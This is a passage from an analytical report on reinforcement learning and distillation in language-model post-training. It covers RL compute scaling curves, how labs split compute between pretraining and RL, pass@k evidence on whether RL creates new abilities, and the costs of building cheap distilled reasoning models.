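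Khatri and colleagues measured the returns directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They tested design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and checked each component by removing it in a run of 16,000. Finally they ran the recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, though on newer chips and a far smaller model. Throughout, they measured the success rate R on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted it to the compute C:

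R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Fitting the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, and the fitted curve correctly predicted the second half of the run. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, would have predicted a ceiling of 100%. With B at 1.70, going from half of the possible gain to 90% takes 3.6 times as much compute, and reaching 99% takes another fourfold increase.

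Changes to the training recipe can raise the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer rollouts also raised it but slowed early progress. A better model made an even larger difference. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used.

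These results make it hard to believe a straight line extrapolated across a million-fold increase in compute. On one model and one set of problems, the gains run out long before that, while a larger model or longer rollouts start a new curve with a higher ceiling. Ord's figure of 1,000,000 therefore has much weaker support than his point that further growth gets expensive once reinforcement learning matches pretraining in compute. That point is right, and it follows from the table above without any estimate of slopes.

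### The best split of a fixed budget

Khatri and colleagues did not vary the amount of pretraining, so their curve cannot show how to divide a budget between the stages. Shen and colleagues did vary it, using chess models small enough to train many times. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning amounts and found that more pretraining raises both the score a model reaches with a given amount of reinforcement learning and the gain from each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

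Under the fitted law, reinforcement learning's best share of compute rises with the budget between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The share is about 20% where the best model size is 50 million parameters and 28% where it is 680 million. At small budgets, the model is too weak to learn much from its attempts, so extra compute is more useful in pretraining. As the budget grows, extra pretraining helps less, so the best share for reinforcement learning increases.

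These are shares of FLOP. If reinforcement learning runs at 10% utilisation and pretraining at 23% (the midpoints of Denain and Wu's main ranges), reinforcement learning with 28% of the FLOP would take 47% of the GPU-hours. A developer with a budget in dollars would therefore do somewhat less reinforcement learning than the law recommends. The open models with published costs are still far below this level, at 10% of GPU-hours or less. If the chess result carries over to language models, their developers had good reason to do more reinforcement learning.

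It is uncertain whether the chess result holds for language models. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, and more pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement. But they did not calculate the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning for that model. The chess result also depends on scoring a single answer per puzzle. When the models had 16 tries, extra pretraining often helped more than extra reinforcement learning.

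Theory suggests that reinforcement learning's share of compute may not keep growing indefinitely. In the simplified learner of Patel and colleagues, the best share can rise with the budget and then fall. It also depends on the quality of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning helps more when those examples contain more errors. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary training environments. A share calculated for chess puzzles may therefore be wrong for software engineering.

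### What is known about closed laboratories

The leading closed laboratories publish very little about how they divide their compute. The available figures come from company disclosures, reports by journalists or analysts, and inferences by outsiders.

When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart indicating a tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3. The chart very likely counts only reinforcement learning compute, though this is an inference. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025), the earliest version of o1 on the chart had 10,000 times less compute than o3 but still scored about 25% on AIME. A model is very unlikely to have reached that score if the chart showed all the compute used to train it. The absolute amounts remain unknown.

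Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. His statement discloses Anthropic's direction, but he was presumably guessing about other companies.

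The clearest disclosure of a large reinforcement learning share comes from xAI. In July 2025, its *Grok 4* described reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times more compute than before. Palazzolo's article for The Information, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the company's figure as ten times the reinforcement learning compute of Grok 3. R&D World reported that a co-founder also claimed ten times more than any rival model, but xAI had no way of knowing its rivals' figures.

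Ord inferred from a chart at the launch that reinforcement learning used about half of the two stages' total compute. The company did not say whether it was counting FLOP or GPU-hours. If it meant GPU-hours, reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP could be from about 12% to 30%, using the midpoints of Denain and Wu's two utilisation ranges.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base of GPT-4o. They credit 18 months of progress to post-training alone. If they are right, the cost of the base stayed fixed while reinforcement learning grew, so reinforcement learning's share of the total rose. But they also describe OpenAI feeding data from its post-training work back into mid-training, so reinforcement learning probably does not account for all of the progress.

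The same analysts estimated that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. They think Google used more to post-train Gemini 3, but still little compared with other laboratories. For Alibaba's Qwen models, they estimated that post-training took around 5% as much compute as pretraining.

Statements from 2026 describe the trend but not how compute is split. SemiAnalysis cites Amodei as saying that reinforcement learning now scales the way pretraining once did, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Each equal gain therefore takes a fixed multiple of the training time the previous one took, and SemiAnalysis calls such scaling enormously expensive.

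In its May 2025 article, Epoch AI also forecast that reasoning training would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026, then slow to their growth rate of about fourfold a year. This assumed that reasoning training was near the level of R1 and would keep growing tenfold every three to five months. Two months later, xAI announced reinforcement learning at pretraining scale. Because the forecast concerned the most advanced training, one company is enough to confirm it, provided that xAI's phrase means roughly equal compute.

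The forecast did not come true across the industry. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google and Alibaba were far from an equal split at the start of 2026. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to equality but had not quite reached it, which fits poorly with Kourabi and Patel's estimate for Google. Epoch AI also started from an early estimate of R1's compute that was about five times too high, but at the assumed growth rate, correcting it delays the crossing by only two to four months.

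### What could bring the share down

The most direct way to cut the cost of reinforcement learning is to make rollouts cheaper. Developers can choose tasks that the model sometimes solves, give more attempts to the tasks that need them, or use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens at a time for the large one to check. They can also get more from each batch of rollouts. *Skip What You Can Predict* (Swapnil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes two trial updates on a batch, predicts where further updates would lead, moves part of the way there and then makes one real update. Models of up to 7 billion parameters trained this way reached the same scores as with standard methods, in fewer steps and less time. In a run like Olmo 3's, where the chips that update the model are mostly idle, the benefit would come mainly from the fewer steps, since every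 step needs new rollouts.

But a company may use efficiency gains to train more. xAI said it had made training six times more compute-efficient for Grok 4, and it still increased the compute more than tenfold.

Distillation provides more feedback than reinforcement learning's single score per attempt, because a teacher model can correct every token the student writes. It does not eliminate reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek first had to train V4's specialist teachers that way. Distillation saves more compute when the teachers already exist. Nvidia fine-tuned its Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning written by R1 before starting reinforcement learning, which then took 140,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that this was less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the original base model. That figure excludes the compute DeepSeek used for R1.

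A shortage of tasks could also hold reinforcement learning back. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks and their checkers. Kourabi and Patel describe one automated pipeline that started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks.

New pretraining runs would lower reinforcement learning's share of compute even if spending on it stayed the same. If pretraining and reinforcement learning use equal compute and the next base model takes ten times as much, reinforcement learning falls from 50% of the total to 9%. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining, so it may be moving in this direction. But the drop might not last. Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning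 in their experiments, which gives a company with a stronger base model a reason to expand reinforcement learning again.

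## Does post-training create new abilities or bring out those of the base model?

Post-training may only make a model more reliable at things it learned in pretraining, or it may add abilities the base model never had. If it only improves reliability, most of the difficulty of matching a strong model lies in pretraining, and a company that publishes a good base model removes most of that difficulty. If it adds abilities, more of the difficulty shifts to post-training as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, so a free base model is worth less.

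Researchers have argued about this since 2025, and the evidence points to a mixed answer. Short reinforcement learning runs on familiar kinds of problems mostly make the model answer correctly more often. Longer runs on tasks slightly too hard for the base model can produce solutions the base model almost never finds. In both cases, the result depends heavily on how good the base model is.

### Counting successes over many attempts

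Much of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). In a made-up example, a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but its pass@100 falls from about 99% to about 60%.

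| Model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems. Researchers therefore use pass@1 to measure reliability, and pass@k at a large k to measure how many problems a model can solve at all.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3 ÷ 6, or 50%.

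### The case for bringing out existing ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models did better on every benchmark when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

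The base models could also solve nearly everything that the trained ones could. The 7-billion-parameter base solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and its trained version solved 19 of the same problems and no others. Results were similar for code and for mathematics with images, although those comparisons started from instruction-tuned models. In a sample of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

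Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and read the solutions to the hardest of those. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems it got right. The trained model had one for four of its six. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests, so the coding results support the same conclusion.

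They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 themselves and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

More training made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and is limited by it. But a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, by training it on R1's outputs, scored well above its base at every k, because it had learned from a stronger model.

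Even if this conclusion is right, post-training matters a great deal. After 450 steps, the trained model's success rate on a single attempt was 41 percentage points below the base model's success rate when given 256 tries. The gaps were similar for six reinforcement learning algorithms compared after 150 steps. A user who can't check 256 answers gets little from an ability that appears once in 256 attempts, so a developer with a free base model still needs the skill to bring that ability out.

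Two studies support the view that short training mostly brings out existing ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. Almost a quarter of its individual attempts succeeded, so these weren't hard problems for it.

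Du and colleagues also examined the internal signals of a second small model. Short reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 17.5%. They then went back to the model from before this training and directly strengthened the signals that training had strengthened, which raised the share to 19.2%. Those signals mostly stood for arithmetic symbols, step breaks and other formatting. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, so the early gain came largely from writing answers in a form the grader could read. But when they trained the model for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30% to about 41%, which formatting can't explain.

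### Evidence for new ability

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was pretrained on, so it is hard to prove that an ability is new. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining small models of 100 million parameters entirely on synthetic arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

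On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, in line with Yue and colleagues' results. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's "edge of competence" because the base model usually fails there but occasionally succeeds. They concluded that the two sides of the debate don't really contradict each other, since one tested tasks that pretraining had covered well and the other tasks it had barely covered.

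Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed new abilities as they formed. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens. The harder strings needed more steps than fit into that limit, so to solve them the model had to merge steps that it had only seen separately. For example, the two rules above turn "bae" into "bc" and then "a", so a model can replace "bae" with "a" directly.

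On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Merged steps began to increase only after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single steps at around 12,500.

Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts is cheaper than reinforcement learning and improved the model faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. The model also learned to copy the invalid steps that appeared in some of these attempts. Reinforcement learning suppressed many of these steps because it also used failed attempts, where they were more common.

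Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it the individual steps. The circuits were again grouped by difficulty, with 40 at each level. At the four levels where step-by-step solutions exceeded the limit, the fine-tuned model rarely solved any circuit in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at those levels within 16 attempts. It also correctly applied, on seven of nine circuits, a shortcut that training had never required.

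The token limit makes this result look stronger than it is. With more tokens, the starting model might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time. Through training, the model learned to do the work in fewer steps, which is a real gain but a smaller one than learning to solve a kind of problem it couldn't solve at any length.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence from a commercial coding agent, which the company built by further training an open model. During reinforcement learning, the average score and the best score among K attempts rose together, both on tasks held out from training and on Cursor's own benchmark. Cursor takes this as a sign that the training increased the range of problems the model can solve. That interpretation depends heavily on K, but Cursor's discussion of the result doesn't give its value. If K was 8 or 16, the result doesn't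 conflict with the earlier finding, because Yue and colleagues' trained models also outperformed their base models at small k.

### Why the results differ

Training length accounts for part of the conflict. Yue and colleagues' own longest run had 450 steps of 1,024 rollouts. Even if every rollout had reached the 8,192-token maximum, the run would have taken about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, hundreds of times less than R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, merged steps hadn't begun to spread after 450 iterations, so a study that stopped there would have found no new strategy. The two experiments differ too much to compare their step counts directly, but the second shows that a short run can miss a late effect.

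Longer training alone isn't enough, because pass@256 kept falling as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. They used only 2,000 training problems, so in 450 steps the model went through each one about 29 times, whereas Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice. By the end, Yue's model solved 42.5% of the training problems on a single attempt but only 28.3% of new ones. Part of the gain was probably memorisation, which could also help explain why pass@256 fell.

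The choice of tasks also matters. The base models had probably seen a lot of school and competition mathematics in pretraining, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to add. Training on problems that are far too hard doesn't help either, because every attempt fails. To address this, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems at the limit of the model's ability in each of three rounds, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base. Some of that ability came from the teacher, so the result shows a way past the base model's limit with outside help, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning can get past it alone.

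Coding agents may also have more room to improve than models that answer in one go. An agent sees the result of each command and can correct itself, so it encounters situations that no text in its pretraining data described. Yue and colleagues suggested that training with this kind of interaction might get past the limit they had found.

The remaining disagreement is largely about how rare a correct answer must be before it counts as absent from the base model. Shen and colleagues counted a correct chess move as discovered if reinforcement learning raised it from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. This happened mainly on hard puzzles, while on easy ones the training mostly reinforced correct moves the model already preferred. But a move with a 4% probability has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts, so by the standard of pass@64 the model could already find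 it.

If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the base model can produce each move but finds the whole solution only about once in 15,600 attempts. Reinforcement learning can raise the probability of each move until the model often finds the whole solution. It is reasonable to call the result a new ability, even though every part of it came from the base model.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse on some problems. Shen and colleagues found that, on the hard puzzles, it often reinforced the wrong move the model already preferred. These losses offset many of the gains, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat for their larger models while pass@1 kept rising.

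### How much depends on the base

Both sides agree that reinforcement learning needs some existing ability in the base model to build on. In the chess experiments, models with a lower loss at the end of pretraining, meaning they predicted the next token better, tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found that the rank correlation between loss and score, which is −1 if a lower loss always goes with a higher score, strengthened from −0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning to −0.99 at the largest. More reinforcement learning therefore didn't even out the differences between the base models.

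Cursor tested the same relationship on a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active:

1. It gave copies of the model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, at evenly spaced steps on a logarithmic scale.
2. It fine-tuned each copy on the same small dataset and measured the loss.
3. It put each copy through an identical reinforcement learning run.

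The copies with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps, so the benefit of continued pretraining lasted through that later training. Three copies are too few to establish the exact shape of the relationship between loss and reward, and the weaker copies might have caught up in a longer run. The experiment is still useful evidence because the copies differed only in how much continued pretraining they had received.

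A small amount of pretraining data can determine whether reinforcement learning extends a skill to a new setting. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and on only the simplest problems in a second setting, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve longer problems there. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even the longest ones.

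How the data are arranged also matters. In the letter-rewriting experiment, models learned to merge steps only if their pretraining data contained several reductions in a row. A model that had seen roughly as many reductions, but more scattered, mostly failed to do so.

A model also needs to have a suitable strategy before reinforcement learning can select it. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on synthetic problems to reason either forwards from the start or backwards from the goal. Reinforcement learning extended their skill from 2–5-step problems to 6–9-step problems. Accuracy then levelled off at about 60% for the forward reasoners and 50% for the backward ones, and neither kind developed the other strategy. A model fine-tuned on both strategies did better because it learned which to use for each type of problem.

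Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer written reasoning, so if a developer uses reinforcement learning to make up for a weak base model, the result may need more tokens for the same task than a model built on a stronger base.

A strong free base therefore saves an outsider the cost of pretraining and makes each GPU-hour of reinforcement learning more productive. If a leading company keeps a better base to itself, outsiders using a weaker open one will probably get less from the same reinforcement learning budget, which limits how far they can catch up.

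### Knowledge missing from the base

Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts. A model that has never seen the date of an obscure treaty can only guess it, and a score of 0 rules out just one of many possible answers. Supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining can teach facts directly, because their training text contains them. How well this works matters to developers who filter their pretraining data, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to teach the model what was removed.

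*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. The researchers removed text about certain dangerous biology topics from the pretraining data, which lowered the models' scores on questions about those topics without measurably harming other abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering is less effective for a model that can search for documents.

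The fine-tuning in this test was small by company standards. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or fewer than ten GPU-hours on an H100 at the utilisation that Olmo 3's developers achieved. The result is good evidence that light fine-tuning doesn't restore filtered knowledge, but much weaker evidence about continued pretraining on billions of tokens, which a well-funded developer could afford if it had the text.

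## How cheaply can an open base model be turned into a reasoning model?

In early 2025, small teams turned open models into competent reasoners on competition mathematics for between about $14 and $4,500 of GPU time. They could do this because other companies had already paid for a good starting model and for a stronger model whose written reasoning the teams could copy. Reinforcement learning without such a teacher cost more and gave weaker results on models of similar size.

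### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 requests and answers written by an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, cost under $600 and resembled a commercial assistant in casual use. Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues warned in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such models copied the style of the model they imitated but not its factual accuracy. They thought better base models would help more than further imitation.

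Imitation worked much better once teacher models wrote out long reasoning, because a student model could then learn from the steps as well as the answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to generate a reasoning trace for each. They kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted, and used them to fine-tune Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

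A grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces correct. Selecting good questions mattered more than having correct traces. Training on a random 1,000 questions gave a score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 GPU-hours.

NovaSky's *Sky-T1* describes a similar project at Berkeley with the same starting model. The team collected solutions from Alibaba's open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, discarded the wrong ones and fine-tuned the starting model on the remaining 17,000 examples. Training took 19 hours on 8 H100s and cost about $450. The method gave only modest gains on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which often repeated themselves.

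In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on only 817 examples and reached 57.1% on AIME. They report that earlier fine-tuning on about a hundred times as many examples had reached 6.5%. In their view, the model already has the mathematical knowledge from pretraining, and a few good examples show it how to use that knowledge in a long solution. But the cost also includes selecting those examples from tens of millions of problems, partly by testing which ones were difficult for R1 and other strong reasoning models.

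DeepSeek used far more data, about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on these examples, without reinforcement learning. At the speed of Olmo 3's reasoning fine-tuning, training the 32-billion-parameter model would have taken roughly 3,500 to 5,300 H100-hours, or $7,000 to $11,000.

The table also includes two reinforcement learning projects, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero and DeepScaleR. The costs cover only the final training.

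| Model | Starting model | Training | Cost | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 Gemini traces | about $14 | 50.0% |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 worked solutions | under $100 (estimate) | 57.1% |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 QwQ traces | $450 | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 examples from DeepSeek | $7,000–$11,000 (estimate) | 72.6% |
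| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 800,000 examples from DeepSeek | not given | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | RL, over 10,000 steps | not given | 47.0% |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL on 40,000 problems | $4,500 | 43.1% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In the s1 experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in score between training on 1,000 traces and on all 59,000 ran from −13 to +20 points. Scores this imprecise can't be used to rank s1, LIMO and Sky-T1 reliably, but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's lead over s1 and Sky-T1 is large enough to be meaningful.

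These scores were impressive in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1-preview scored 40% to 45%, but they are low by 2026 standards. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* describes a model with only 3 billion parameters that scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME. Its developers didn't disclose the GPU-hours, so we don't know whether the higher score was as cheap to achieve.

### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

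A developer can also skip the traces and train a base model directly with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. TinyZero, a Berkeley project from January 2025, did this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base for under $30. The model learned to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and began to check its attempts and try again. The demonstration covered one simple game, and the model was far from a general reasoner.

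Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, using only 8,000 problems. Their model also developed long reasoning and self-correction.

DeepSeek tested both approaches on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps, and fine-tuned another on the examples it had made with R1:

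| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation scored higher on all four tests, which covered competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). It probably also took much less compute. The reinforcement learning run generated over 5 million attempts, at 512 per step, while distillation made two or three passes over 800,000 finished examples.

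One reason is that the 32-billion-parameter model had to find good strategies by itself, whereas R1 had already found them with a much larger base. DeepSeek saw the same problem in early experiments with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models, which became repetitive as their answers grew longer and barely improved on AIME. Distillation can also give a small model solutions that it would rarely find by itself, as Yue and colleagues showed.

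Another reason is that distillation skips the search for good strategies. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute on this search. Once a model has found a good strategy, another model can learn it without repeating the failed attempts.

The comparison leaves out the 147,000 GPU-hours of post-training that R1 took to find those strategies. For a company that wants to surpass every available teacher, the 47.0% result is more relevant. DeepSeek similarly concluded that distillation is economical, but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

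Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together. Luo, Tan and colleagues made DeepScaleR by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which raised its AIME score from 28.8% to 43.1%. They kept answers short at first and raised the length limit in stages to 24,000 tokens, so that early training didn't waste compute on long wrong answers. The run took 3,800 A100-hours. They estimated that repeating R1's reinforcement learning, with about 8,000 steps and answers of up to 32,000 tokens, would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even for a model this small.

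### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation has a weakness. The student learns only from text that the teacher wrote, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher would never make, it is soon in a situation that its training didn't cover. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write and the teacher grade:

1. The student writes an answer to a question.
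2. The teacher processes that answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token, given everything the student had written up to that point.
3. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The training program makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats the process with new answers.

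If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the score is ln(0.05) − ln(0.5), or about −2.3. If both gave it the same probability, the score is zero. The score's average over the student's answers is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's.

In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher model gives low scores to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows from what the student had already written.

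The method is also cheap to run. The smaller student does all the writing, and the teacher needs only one forward pass over the text. It can even grade unfinished answers. Thinking Machines Lab cites Alibaba's figures for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned from a teacher's traces:

| Further training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% |
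| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% |

On-policy distillation reached a higher score with a tenth of the GPU-hours, not counting the teacher's training.

Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own test, starting from an 8-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on 400,000 traces. On-policy distillation raised the model's AIME score from 60% to 70%, with an estimated 9 to 30 times less compute than fine-tuning on more traces. The 30-fold figure includes the compute the teacher would need to write those traces. The company did not run the longer fine-tuning, but extrapolated that it would take about 2 million traces in total. The comparison also leaves out the first 400,000 traces. If they are included, the saving from the base model onwards is about three- to fourfold.

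In another experiment, the company trained a model with reinforcement learning, then distilled it into the base model it had started from. The base model matched the trained model using 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning had. This helps later developers who can distill from an existing teacher, but the company still had to pay for the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

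*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, late 2026) found limits to the method. The researchers separately distilled two reinforcement-trained models into the 1.5-billion-parameter model from which both had started. The student became more reliable but solved no new problems. Before distillation, it solved 73 problems from the 2024 to 2026 AIMEs at least once in up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterwards it solved 65 or 63 of them, depending on the teacher, though with only 256 attempts per problem.

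Training failed badly when Qwen3-4B taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been fine-tuned first. Almost every answer ran to the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher rarely writes such text itself, but it gave high scores to the student's long, repetitive answers. Fine-tuning the student first, or ignoring answers that hit the limit, reduced the problem.

A stronger teacher doesn't always help more. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, found that DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model learned a lot from a version of itself trained further with reinforcement learning, but little from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which scored higher. On-policy distillation worked better for weak students after enough fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions, even when that fine-tuning had barely raised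 their accuracy. A developer starting from a raw base model should therefore expect to pay for both fine-tuning and distillation.

The gains can also be narrow. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained student models from Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on problems like those in training. On harder competition problems, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from. This loss disappeared in experiments that combined a stronger teacher with broader training data.

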